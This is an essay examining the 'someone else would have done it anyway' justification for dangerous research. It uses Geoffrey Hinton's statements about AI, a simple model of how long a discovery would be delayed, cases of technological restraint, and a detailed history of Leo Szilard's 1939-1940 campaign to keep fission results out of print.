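# "Someone else would have done it anyway" as a justification for dangerous research

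## What the argument claims

People use the replaceability argument to defend dangerous work. They argue that if they had not done it, someone else would have, so they did nothing wrong, or nothing very wrong. Physicists have used it to defend their work on nuclear weapons, virologists their work on altered pathogens, and security researchers their work on software flaws. The argument combines a factual claim about what other people would have done with a moral claim about what follows from that fact, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

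Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist, spent his career on neural networks, the mathematical systems behind current AI, which learn skills by analysing data. In May 2023 he announced that he had left Google and told The New York Times (2023) that a part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself "with the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." In earlier years, when people asked how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb, and say that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. Unlike that answer, the newer one makes a claim about what other people would have done, and that claim can be wrong.

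At a conference in December 2025, Jany Hejuan Zhao, who chairs the media company TMTPost, asked Hinton whether he had regrets. Hinton said that a few people such as Newton and Einstein would have left a long gap, but "if I hadn't been around, things might have been delayed a week or two" (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Many others were working on similar ideas, so he did not feel very guilty. He has kept to this position. "It would have been developed without me," he told the BBC programme Newsnight, adding that in the same circumstances he would make the same decisions again (The Indian Express, *‘They will wipe us out’*).

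Taken literally, the 2023 statement is an inevitability claim, that somebody would have done this sooner or later. It is hard to refute because it sets no date. The 2025 estimate is a replacement claim. It names a period within which others would have filled the gap, so one can ask whether the period is right. Hinton's own recollections cast doubt on that period. In the same conversation he told Zhao that 20 or 40 years ago perhaps a hundred people worldwide worked on such ideas, which gave each of them a reasonable chance of finding a good one. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton*, recorded in 2024, he recalled that most AI researchers thought the approach hopeless and that their journals refused to publish work on it. A field that small and unpopular seems unlikely to have had many people who could have replaced him. But "things" in the estimate is vague,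 and if it means AI as a whole, the delay might have been only a week or two even if one particular method had come years later, provided that other methods made up the time.

### Counterfactual and delay

Both statements are about what would have happened if the act had not been done. Nobody can observe that, so people infer it from what rivals knew at the time, what money and equipment they had, and how far they had got. The person making the inference often has the strongest reason to want a particular answer.

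Delay is how much later the result would have come without this contributor. It can range from a few hours, when a rival is about to finish, to forever, when nobody else would have done the work. Most real cases lie somewhere in between, so saying only that someone else would have done it leaves out much of what one needs to know. Hinton's answer to Zhao also gives a reason to care how long the delay is. He does regret, a bit, that AI is arriving faster than he expected and that people may not have enough time to work out how to live with it. If time is scarce, even a modest delay is worth something.

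### The five steps

Written out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Someone else would have done it.
2. They would have done it soon.
3. Their version would have been no better.
4. Refusing would have changed nothing else.
5. An act that makes no difference is permissible.

Steps 1 to 4 are factual claims. Step 5 is a moral principle, and no evidence about rival laboratories could support or undermine it. People who use the argument rarely state all five steps. Hinton's 2023 sentence contains only the first, and his 2025 estimate adds the second.

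An invented case shows how the argument's steps can be separated. A government laboratory offers a chemist a job making a new nerve agent. She accepts, reasoning that the laboratory would otherwise hire someone else.

Suppose that only five other people know the chemistry. Any of them could finish as quickly as she could and would produce the same poison, but all five have already turned the laboratory down. She is right about how fast and how skilled a replacement would be, but she has no replacement, so step 1 fails. "Would anyone else have done it?" covers this step, and the two sections after it compare the step with the historical record, first on Leo Szilard's attempt to withhold fission results and then on the German bomb programme and the hydrogen bomb.

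Now suppose one of the five would say yes, but only after finishing a contract that has four years to run. The same weapon would be built without her, so by taking the job she brings it forward by four years. Whether that is a small thing or a terrible one depends on what would have happened in those four years. Only step 2 fails here, and "How much it matters to bring an inevitable discovery forward" discusses that failure.

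In another case, the replacement can start on Monday but is a poorer chemist. His agent breaks down after a few weeks in storage, so the army cannot stockpile it. Step 3 fails here because his weapon is less dangerous than the one she would have made. Had he been equally able and more reckless, step 3 would have held, and she could have made the stronger claim that she did some good by keeping him out. The section "Better me than someone worse" covers that defence.

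Step 4 can fail even when the replacement is her equal and starts on the same day. The nerve agent is then ready at the same time whatever she does, but her refusal can have other effects. Two junior colleagues may leave because she did, she may spend the next ten years working on antidotes, or a legislator may hear of her refusal and ask why she said no. If she accepts, a laboratory in another country may learn that she has joined and recruit a chemist, who then gives the same reason for accepting. "When every group uses the same argument" discusses that last possibility.

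Finally, suppose that the replacement is as quick and as good, nobody notices her choice, and she has nothing better to do with her time. The four factual steps are then all true. Many people would accept these facts and still say that she may not make a weapon for poisoning people, which means they reject step 5. The philosopher Jonathan Glover used a weapons scientist of this kind to test the principle, and "Moral responsibility for harm that would have happened anyway" discusses his case. Judges have had to settle a version of the same question, which "How courts treat harm that would have happened anyway" covers. Several steps are in dispute at once in the cases of bird flu and horsepox research, software flaws, and AI developers, which have their own sections. AI companies now give this argument for building systems they call dangerous.

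Because the argument needs every step, moderate doubts add up. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each factual step, granted the ones before it, should be only about 41 per cent sure of all four together. This figure needs caution, because any claim will look improbable if it is split into enough steps, and the first three steps tend to be true or false together. In a crowded field, a replacement probably exists, probably works fast and is probably about as good. Steps 2 and 3 can also be partly true. A replacement who takes six months longer, or whose weapon is slightly worse, weakens the chemist's defence without destroying it.

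### What people conclude from it

Someone who says "somebody else would have done it" may be arguing that the act was right, that the person who did it deserves less blame, or that holding back is pointless, and each of these conclusions needs different support.

The first two differ in the way a justification differs from an excuse. To justify an act is to claim that it was right. If making a small amount of the nerve agent were the only way to develop an antidote before an attack, the chemist would be justified. To excuse an act is to accept that it was wrong but reduce the blame. If the laboratory had threatened her children, making the weapon would still have been wrong, and anyone who could have stopped her should have, but few people would condemn her. She must also stop once the threat ends, whereas a justified act may continue for as long as its justification lasts.

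Step 5, as listed, yields a justification because it makes the act permissible. Anyone who wants only an excuse can replace it with a weaker principle, that an agent whose act makes no difference deserves less blame. One can consistently accept the weaker principle and reject the stronger one, and much of the disagreement about the argument arises because one side asserts the weaker principle while the other attacks the stronger.

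Hinton calls the argument that someone else would have done it an "excuse", and he takes consolation from it. But he usually gives a second defence alongside it. When Lazarus asked him about regret in an interview for *The Spectator*, Hinton repeated the standard excuse, then added that until very recently the benefits had looked great and certain and the risks distant and doubtful, so working on AI "was a wise decision at the time." This second defence is a justification, and it doesn't depend on what other researchers would have done. He made the same point to Zhao by distinguishing guilty regret, for something you knew was wrong when you did it, from the regret that comes with hindsight, and saying he had only the second kind.

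Hinton's ignorance of the risks and the claim that someone else would have done the work are independent defences. His ignorance would still count in his favour if he had been the only person able to do the work. If he had known about the dangers he fears today when he took up neural networks as a graduate student in 1972, he would have only the replaceability argument left. People who build advanced AI now have heard his warnings, so they are much closer to this second position.

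The conclusion that holding back is pointless is of a different sort, because it concerns what to do next. "If they paused in the West, China wouldn't pause," Hinton told Lazarus. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a 2023 radio conversation, he granted that it was not unreasonable to think humanity would be better off without AI, but said that no one nation could stop it. MIT Sloan reported much the same view from a talk, that stopping might be rational but expecting it is naive, partly because companies and countries compete.

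This conclusion does not need step 5. A chemist can believe that her refusal would achieve nothing and that she must refuse anyway, as many conscientious objectors believe about military service. The conclusion also concerns a unilateral pause, in which one company or country stops a line of work without waiting for its rivals. Hinton's estimate of a week or two is for one researcher who drops out while all the others carry on, whereas a pause removes thousands of researchers at once, along with their money and computers. Even if Hinton is right about himself, his estimate does not show how long China would take to replace the whole Western industry.

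The futility of stopping alone also doesn't show that a collective halt would fail. Hinton thinks a powerful world government, or a United Nations that really worked, might be able to halt AI, though he doubts that even this would be enough because AI is so useful. He told The New York Times that companies should not scale up their systems further until they understand whether they can control them, and that the race would not end without some kind of global regulation.

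A person can therefore think a technology is a disaster and still use the replaceability argument about their own part in it. TechRadar's *It might be that we would have been better off* reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* we might have been better off never developing AI. This is compatible with what he told Zhao, because judging the technology means comparing a world with AI to a world without it, while judging Hinton means comparing the world as it is to one in which other people built AI. On his account, the worlds in that second comparison are only a week or two apart.

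### Multiple discovery

Much of the argument's plausibility comes from the history of science, where two or more people have often made the same discovery independently and at about the same time. This pattern is called multiple discovery, and the sociologist Robert K. Merton called such cases "multiples". Isaac Newton and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz both worked out the calculus in the seventeenth century, and Carl Wilhelm Scheele, Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier all have a claim to the discovery of oxygen. People read these cases as a sign of inevitability because, if two people reached a result separately, removing either of them would have left the other, so the result seems to have depended on the state of the field and hardly at all on the person. Calculus required analytic geometry, and once mathematicians had that, more than one of them was in a position to take the next step.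 This makes Newton a poor choice as Hinton's example of an irreplaceable man, at least where the calculus is concerned. But a list of multiples contains only discoveries that had a second discoverer, so it doesn't show how many had none. Most of the discoveries on it were also ones that people were glad to make. Leibniz had no reason to hold back from the calculus, while a second chemist who could make the nerve agent might have several reasons not to make it. For dangerous work, the argument requires that somebody else would have done it, not just that somebody else could have.

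## Would anyone else have done it?

Whether a second chemist would have made the nerve agent is a factual question, and any answer to it is a forecast. Nobody can check the forecast "somebody else would have" without knowing who would have made it and when.

An inevitability claim, like Hinton's 2023 remark, means only that someone would eventually have done the work. Evidence can count against the narrower claim that someone would have done it within a few years, for example if the work needed a reactor and only two countries had one. The most specific version names a rival, such as a laboratory across the border that would have finished by June. An archive or interview may one day show that this version was badly wrong, but it is a much better defence if it is right. People often have evidence only that someone would eventually have done the work, yet take the comfort that would be justified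 if a particular rival had been about to finish it.

### Evidence that a replacement existed

The best evidence that someone else would have done the research is another group already doing it. Physicists in several countries were studying uranium fission in 1939, so each group could point to real competitors. A group that has only shown interest is weaker evidence, and one that merely could have started is weaker still.

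It also matters whether the theory, materials and methods needed for the last step exist, but even when they do, people can leave that step untaken for a long time. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of penicillin. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, yet nobody made a serious attempt to develop it as a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Nobody was trying to hold penicillin back. Someone who predicted in 1928 that a team would have the drug within five years would have been wrong, even though the science and the need both supported the prediction.

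Cost and scarce equipment limit who could step in. Making weapons-grade uranium takes an industrial plant, but a great many fertility laboratories around the world are equipped to edit a human embryo. Motive matters more for dangerous work than for work like penicillin, because a capable rival may find dangerous work repugnant or fear prison.

Finally, repeating a discovery is less risky than making it, because the first researcher may spend years on something that turns out to be impossible, while those who follow know it can be done. The number of researchers who follow a discovery is therefore poor evidence that any of them would have made it. A virologist whose paper draws twenty laboratories into a field can't cite them to show that someone else would have done the work.

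### A simple model of the delay

If there were rivals, a little arithmetic gives a first estimate of how much difference one of them makes. Suppose that n groups work independently on the same problem, and that each succeeds at a constant rate of r per year. One group alone would then take 1/r years on average, and the first success among n groups would take 1/(nr) years. If one group withdraws, the average wait rises to 1/((n−1)r), so the delay is

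1/((n−1)r) − 1/(nr) = 1/(n(n−1)r).

Take r = 0.25, which means that a group working alone would need four years on average.

| Groups at the start | Average wait with all of them | Average wait after one withdraws | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 4 years | 2 years |
| 3 | 16 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 5 | 9.6 months | 12 months | 2.4 months |
| 10 | 4.8 months | 5.3 months | about 16 days |

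The delay shrinks roughly with the square of the number of groups, so it is much shorter in a field with five serious groups than in one with two, though "there were others" is true of both.

These delays are averages that include the cases where withdrawing makes no difference. With five equal groups, there is a four in five chance that another group would have finished first anyway, in which case withdrawing causes no delay. In the remaining case, the other four groups need another year on average, and 2.4 months is one fifth of that year. A group deciding whether to start should use 2.4 months. But most people who say "somebody else would have done it" got there first, and they should use a year, or four years if they had only one rival.

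If the hundred or so people Hinton recalled in the field were all equally likely to succeed, and the field produced an important result every two to four years, then removing one person at random would delay the next result by one to two weeks on average. His estimate of a week or two is therefore quite reasonable for a typical member of the field. But for a result that Hinton reached first, the same assumptions give a delay of two to four years. He was probably not a typical member, which would make the delay longer still.

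### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that the groups are independent, but they rarely are, because rivals read each other's papers. If one of the five groups withdraws, and the other four lose the benefit of its publications and each slow from 0.25 to 0.2 successes a year, the delay is 5.4 months instead of 2.4. A single paper can also create a field. Deliberately cooling the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, a form of geoengineering, was long taboo among climate scientists. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, reports that the taboo broke in 2006, when the influential climate scientist Paul Crutzen published on the subject, and that the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. Before 2006, Crutzen could hardly have pointed to many people who were about to publish on it.

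Rivals also share motives, so a frightening result or a colleague's warning that persuades one group to stop may persuade others. If two of the remaining four stop as well, the wait goes from 9.6 months to two years. Biologists once paused a whole class of recombinant DNA experiments in this way.

Other dependencies shorten the delay. If all five groups are waiting for the same instrument, the result will come soon after the instrument does, and one withdrawal will hardly change the timing. Rivals may also work harder when a competitor leaves, or hire its staff. If the remaining four each speed up from 0.25 to 0.3, the delay falls to about twelve days. They might just as well slow down, because they no longer fear losing.

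The model is useful mainly for seeing which facts would change the answer. The claim that the delay would have been short requires several rivals who were close to equal, did not depend on the claimant's work, and would not have stopped for the same reasons.

### Technologies that people held back

Grace argues that the world pursues barely any of the technologies it could, and that safety or ethical worries have greatly slowed even some valuable ones. If she is right, the historical record doesn't show that a replacement is likely when no one can name one. Her examples of slowed technologies include nuclear energy, geoengineering, gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population) and vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection. She says that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection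 killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has looked at three cases in more depth. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at one to ten trillion dollars a year by the middle of this century. It puts the loss from not running challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, at a similar sum and 100,000 to a million lives during the Covid-19 pandemic. For nuclear power, it puts the yearly loss from restraint at one to ten billion dollars and thousands of lives. These figures are accurate to a factor of ten at best.

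The sums are large, but it is less clear that anyone could have collected them. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show resistance to temptation. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits millions of people a little, and no utility can charge them for it. Pfizer might have gained little from selling its Covid vaccine two months earlier. A physicist with a rival in another country faces a different situation, because the rival's government expects to keep the whole advantage. Also, Italy banned nuclear power while France built a great deal of it, so Italy's restraint isn't evidence that a technology will go unbuilt everywhere.

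Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, has gathered a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, including military projects, but warns that many need further study. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) includes some of them. The physicist Edward Teller planned a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread radioactive dust. Mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

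Some governments in these cases stopped because of risk, treaties or public pressure, and others because of cost, feuds among officials or doubts that the project would work. Only some of these reasons help someone judge whether a rival would have refused. Teller's bomb may never have been built because smaller bombs could already destroy any target it might be used on. Maas thinks restraint is easier when a technology takes many steps with no profit along the way, when one institution controls it, or when the public dislikes it. The first two conditions are also reasons to expect few rivals.

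One person's refusal seldom gets a technology onto such a list. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and animals, had done wartime work on predicting the paths of moving targets. After the war, a guided-missile researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his papers. Wiener refused, and The Atlantic Monthly published his letter in January 1947. He wrote that he would not help to bomb or poison defenceless people, but conceded that the man could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort, which made his protest only a formality. Still, he was glad the paper was hard to find, because the request gave him a chance to raise the moral question in public.

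Missile development went on, as Wiener expected. He had accepted that others would do the work if he didn't, but he refused anyway, partly to influence other scientists. It is hard to say how much he influenced them.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Human reproductive cloning is one of Grace's examples, and it looks like a strong case of restraint. Scientists in Scotland cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced cloned monkeys in 2018. Many fertility clinics could attempt the remaining steps, but many countries have outlawed them, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. Demand is weak, though, because people who want children nearly always have other ways to have them, and cloning often fails in animals. The case is therefore evidence about research whose prerequisites are in place but whose result few people want.

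Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants would inherit, is a better test because more people want it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to create the first genetically modified babies, in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and he spent three years in prison.

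Soon after the announcement, a writer in MIT Technology Review argued that the pace of research had made such a birth inevitable and that someone would do it again. There was some evidence for this. Congress had blocked such pregnancies in the United States in 2015, and American researchers were looking for laboratories in China where they could do the work they could not do at home. *Heritable Human Genome Editing Is Not Inevitable* (Dickenson, Hasson and Darnovsky, 2020) took the opposite view and defended the earlier consensus against heritable changes as correct.

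Nearly eight years after He's announcement, no other team has publicly reported the birth of a gene-edited baby. That counts against a confident claim that someone else would have done it within a year or two. But it does not show how long it would have taken without him, because his case may have deterred the people who would have done it in his place. In 2017, they did not know that the first person to do it would go to prison.

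Money has since returned to the field. In 2025, reporters found three American startups that hoped to edit embryos and perhaps use them in pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, according to Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. Origo's *Jön az à la carte-bébik kora* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that Preventive raised about 30 million dollars from investors including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics to do similar work. Her continued work is a reason to count people as well as organisations when estimating n.

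The title of Kleeman's (2026) Guardian interview, *'There is no way to stop this'*, is Tie's claim that heritable editing is inevitable. Four months later, the work at Tie's company, Origin, suggested that any birth may be some way off. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a New York laboratory where Origin's scientists take stem cells from donated embryos and test which gene editors correct a mutation. Tie said that she was moving slowly and hoped to gather enough data to persuade Congress to lift its ban on the Food and Drug Administration even considering such experiments. That plan only makes sense if the outcome partly depends on what she does, since she would have less need to persuade Congress if nothing could stop heritable editing.

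Others in the field think one company can change the pace for everyone. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told NPR that Origin might rush, make a mistake and set the field back. R. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, fears "genome-editing tourism", in which clinics open wherever the rules are loosest. If she is right, a ban in one country would mostly affect where the next birth happens. In the rate model, this means there are many more possible groups worldwide than in the United States alone.

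### Does everything get built in the end?

In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a careful version of the inevitability claim, which he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture. It says that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He argues that funding may bring one capability sooner than another, but general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making the neglected ones easier to develop, until a tiny effort is enough.

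Bostrom says the conjecture could be false in two ways. A capability might be physically possible but too hard to reach even with endless effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so. He also distinguishes having a capability from using it in any particular way, or at all.

The conjecture is plausible, but it does little to justify a particular act. It covers only whether someone will ever develop a capability, and since people can often reach a capability by several routes, it doesn't imply that anyone would have built a given device. It is consistent with penicillin's eleven idle years and would be consistent with a delay of eleven centuries. The cases of restraint don't refute it, since people could still develop every technology they have held back so far. Grace and Bostrom can both be right, because she is describing what people do over decades and he is describing what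 they do in the very long run. A scientist who wants to know whether refusing will make a difference within her lifetime needs evidence about what happens over decades.

That evidence comes from a selected sample. Inventions that exist are easy to see, and in hindsight it is easy to argue that they were inevitable. Proposals that nobody built are barely recorded, if at all. Maas adds that when a government gives up a weapon out of caution, later observers tend to assume that the weapon would never have worked. Both biases make restraint look rarer than it was.

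People who compile lists of technologies that the world has held back from are looking for restraint, and they include technologies that few people wanted. They can also mistake secrecy for restraint. The Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme in secret, and a list made in 1980 of countries that had given up such weapons might have included it. Lists can also go out of date. Gene-edited babies would have qualified as an unused technology in 2017, but the first known ones were born in 2018.

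A fairer test would start with everything people seriously considered building at some past date and track what became of each proposal. Maas's figures for nuclear weapons come close to this because they start with the 31 to 38 programmes that states undertook or considered. Most of those states gave up, so "they would have built it" was usually false of any one state, even though several did build the bomb.

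## Szilard's attempt to withhold fission results, 1939 to 1940

In the spring of 1939, a group of physicists in Paris and another in New York were close to a result that could lead to an atomic bomb. Physicists in America asked the Paris group not to publish it, and the group refused, partly because it expected others to publish if it did not. Enough letters and cables survive to compare that expectation with what the others were doing. The historian Spencer Weart used them, along with interviews with participants, to reconstruct the story in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

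Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England and later moved to New York, started the effort. He had been thinking about nuclear explosives since 1933. He patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists disliked secrecy in science, and they correctly thought his scheme for releasing nuclear energy would not work. By December 1938 Szilard had also given up on the scheme, and he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Germany, had found that uranium nuclei can split, and he cancelled the withdrawal.

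A neutron that strikes a uranium nucleus can split it in two and release energy, a process called fission. In January 1939, physicists suspected that each split also releases fresh neutrons. If, on average, more than one of these splits another nucleus, the result is a growing chain reaction. If two do, the first split leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the 80th generation alone splits about 10²⁴ nuclei, or roughly half a kilogram of uranium. Some neutrons always escape or are absorbed by nuclei that do not split, so one neutron per fission would not be enough. To find out whether a chain reaction was possible, physicists needed to know how many neutrons a fission releases on average.

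### The request to Paris

Szilard thought the two men most likely to look for these neutrons were Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee who had just arrived at Columbia University in New York, and Frédéric Joliot in Paris, who with his wife Irène Curie had discovered how to make elements radioactive artificially. Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration* that Fermi's first response to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Isidor Rabi, another Columbia physicist, replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

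Szilard wrote to Joliot on 2 February. He said that if fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such work out of the journals. He did not yet ask Joliot to do anything, but said he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on definite steps. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear physics laboratory was, and said nothing about secrecy. No cable came for weeks. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot, recalled that the French assumed the Americans had dropped the idea.

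Szilard had no job and no laboratory, so he borrowed $2,000 from an inventor he knew, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work at Columbia as a guest. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons and saw them in a single afternoon. Fermi's group had designed a different experiment, which worked once they borrowed Szilard's neutron source. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

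They sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, argued with Fermi about whether to publish them. Fermi believed in open publication, but he was outvoted and agreed to ask for a delay. Then they heard that Joliot's group had reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons. Fermi said there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons it releases, and that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would have to do the same, because otherwise Columbia would see his results without sharing its own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

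While Pegram hesitated, Szilard and his friends went ahead. On 31 March, Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Joliot's colleague Hans Halban, cabled Halban with a proposal. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing until it was clear that no harm would follow. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. In Britain, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep the important results secret, but he went along. The only other American group that had seen neutrons come from uranium, at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, also agreed. John Tate, who edited the *Physical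 Review* and handled nearly every important American physics paper, knew of the plan.

### Why the French refused

Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because a news agency, Science Service, had already told the American press about the Carnegie work on 24 February. Their objection rested on a mistake, because the Carnegie group had seen only a few neutrons that fission fragments give off seconds later, and these could not sustain a chain reaction. But a second Science Service release, in March, had described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie one. The French very probably read it, and if so would have believed that the main fact was already out and that someone else was getting the credit.

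Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie neutrons were harmless and that the group had promised to cooperate. Joliot replied the same day, "My opinion is to publish now." Since he refused again within hours of receiving the correction, the mistaken release was probably not his main reason for refusing.

Joliot explained himself to Szilard in a letter of 19 April. He said that he had been among the first to understand Szilard's concern, but that others besides his group and the people Szilard had contacted were working on the question, and that the scientific and popular press had already explained what fission might do. He agreed with a pact in principle, but thought it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. He said these were his only reasons.

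Joliot's colleagues later remembered other reasons for the refusal. He disliked secrecy on principle. They feared that rivals would publish first, and that without the credit they would struggle to raise money for nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, was the idea of two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have been more persuasive. They thought copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union even if every laboratory joined. Memories recorded decades later are less reliable than a letter written that month, but a scientist refusing a colleague's request had good reason not to mention credit and money. Henry Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, gave another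 explanation, that the *Physical Review* had printed a letter sent in before all the Americans had joined.

Pegram then decided that Columbia should publish. He later told Szilard that Rabi had concluded the secret was out after learning, on a visit to Illinois, that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, knew about the Columbia results. But it was Szilard who had told Goldhaber, and Goldhaber had promised to keep quiet. The *Physical Review* printed Szilard and Zinn's paper on 15 April instead of 1 April, as originally scheduled, so the whole effort had delayed it by two weeks.

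On 22 April *Nature* published a second French paper, which estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high and made a chain reaction look much more likely than Columbia's did. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. The French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences. In Weart's view, the paper led to official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, and Szilard's effort had come "within an inch of success" before it failed.

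### Whether it would have come out anyway

The claim that someone else would have done it anyway was true of the discovery itself. Groups at Columbia and in Paris found within weeks of each other that fission releases neutrons. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, a set of his drafts and notes, Szilard wrote in 1963 that the groups had reached this conclusion independently. If Joliot had never looked for the neutrons in Paris, physicists would still have known about them by April 1939.

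Szilard was asking Joliot to delay publication, so the question was whether someone else would have published. The French, like Fermi, believed that scientists everywhere were working on neutrons from fission. Many laboratories were studying fission, but most of them were not measuring neutrons. Weart found that only one other group was then doing a similar experiment. This was the Columbia group, which was offering to withhold its own results if Joliot withheld his.

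The rate model's delays assume that the remaining groups carry on. Here both groups would have withdrawn, so the delay would have lasted until a third group began the work, finished it and decided to publish. That might not have taken long. Detecting the neutrons was not hard to repeat, since Szilard had done it in one afternoon with borrowed money, and Louis Turner's review of fission research in January 1940 cited nearly a hundred papers from the previous year. But counting the neutrons was harder than detecting them, and Weart says that few places had the strong radioactive source, the ingenuity and the interest in chain reactions that the work required. The results were all in print by the end of June 1939, yet Szilard complained that from then until the spring of 1940 nobody in the United States ran a single experiment to find out whether natural uranium could sustain a chain reaction.

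A guess of several months to a year seems reasonable. Even a delay that short could have mattered, because war broke out in September, a little over four months after the French paper, and scientists in France, Germany and Britain then stopped publishing on fission. A third group in one of those countries would have had to publish before then for its result to become public.

It is harder to judge how much the delay would have helped. A German group could have counted the neutrons itself without publishing, and the first French note had already given it a reason to try. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found in *Nuclear Fission* that the possibility of an atomic bomb was common knowledge in 1939, although physicists thought it too distant to worry much about. Joos, Harteck and Groth might therefore have written their letters a few months later for some other reason. The French paper also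 alerted Britain, so even someone who cared only about beating Germany could not be sure that publication did net harm.

### What physicists withheld in 1940

In July 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that the really dangerous questions had not yet come up, and that physicists might still set up "a sort of second line of defense". This attempt went much better, although the American government at first did nothing to help. A committee under Lyman Briggs was supposed to coordinate work on uranium, and Szilard asked it to handle secrecy too. He suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing, because they had not yet made their names. At a meeting in April 1940 an admiral told the scientists they could censor themselves if they thought it necessary.

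Szilard had already held back a paper of his own, which calculated that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* in February 1940 and asked the journal not to print it yet. He was partly using it to bargain, and told Albert Einstein that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action on uranium. Einstein's letter about this led to another meeting of the committee. Szilard's correspondence with Tate and Mitchell (1940), the journal's editor and its publications manager, includes a request of 23 May for a further delay, which Briggs had asked for. In April Szilard had also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student working with Fermi, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

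In late May Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper and asked whether he should withhold it. Turner had worked out that uranium-238, the common form of uranium, would absorb neutrons in a reactor and turn into a new element that might itself undergo fission. Neither Szilard nor Fermi had thought of this. The new element was plutonium, which fuelled the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which wrongly implied that an official secrecy scheme existed, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

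Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had produced neptunium, the first step on Turner's route to plutonium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. They were not defying anyone, but had not connected their work on new elements with the fission problem. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. A voluntary scheme can fail because a member cheats, but also because someone outside it does not see that a result is dangerous. Agreement among the people who worry about the danger does nothing to prevent the second kind of failure.

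The protests helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, who was setting up a censorship committee within the National Research Council. Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated the papers by post, cleared the harmless ones for publication and withheld the rest. He promised that the withheld papers would eventually appear with their original dates and a note crediting their authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without any government involvement. Smyth called the arrangement very successful, and it still nominally existed in June 1945.

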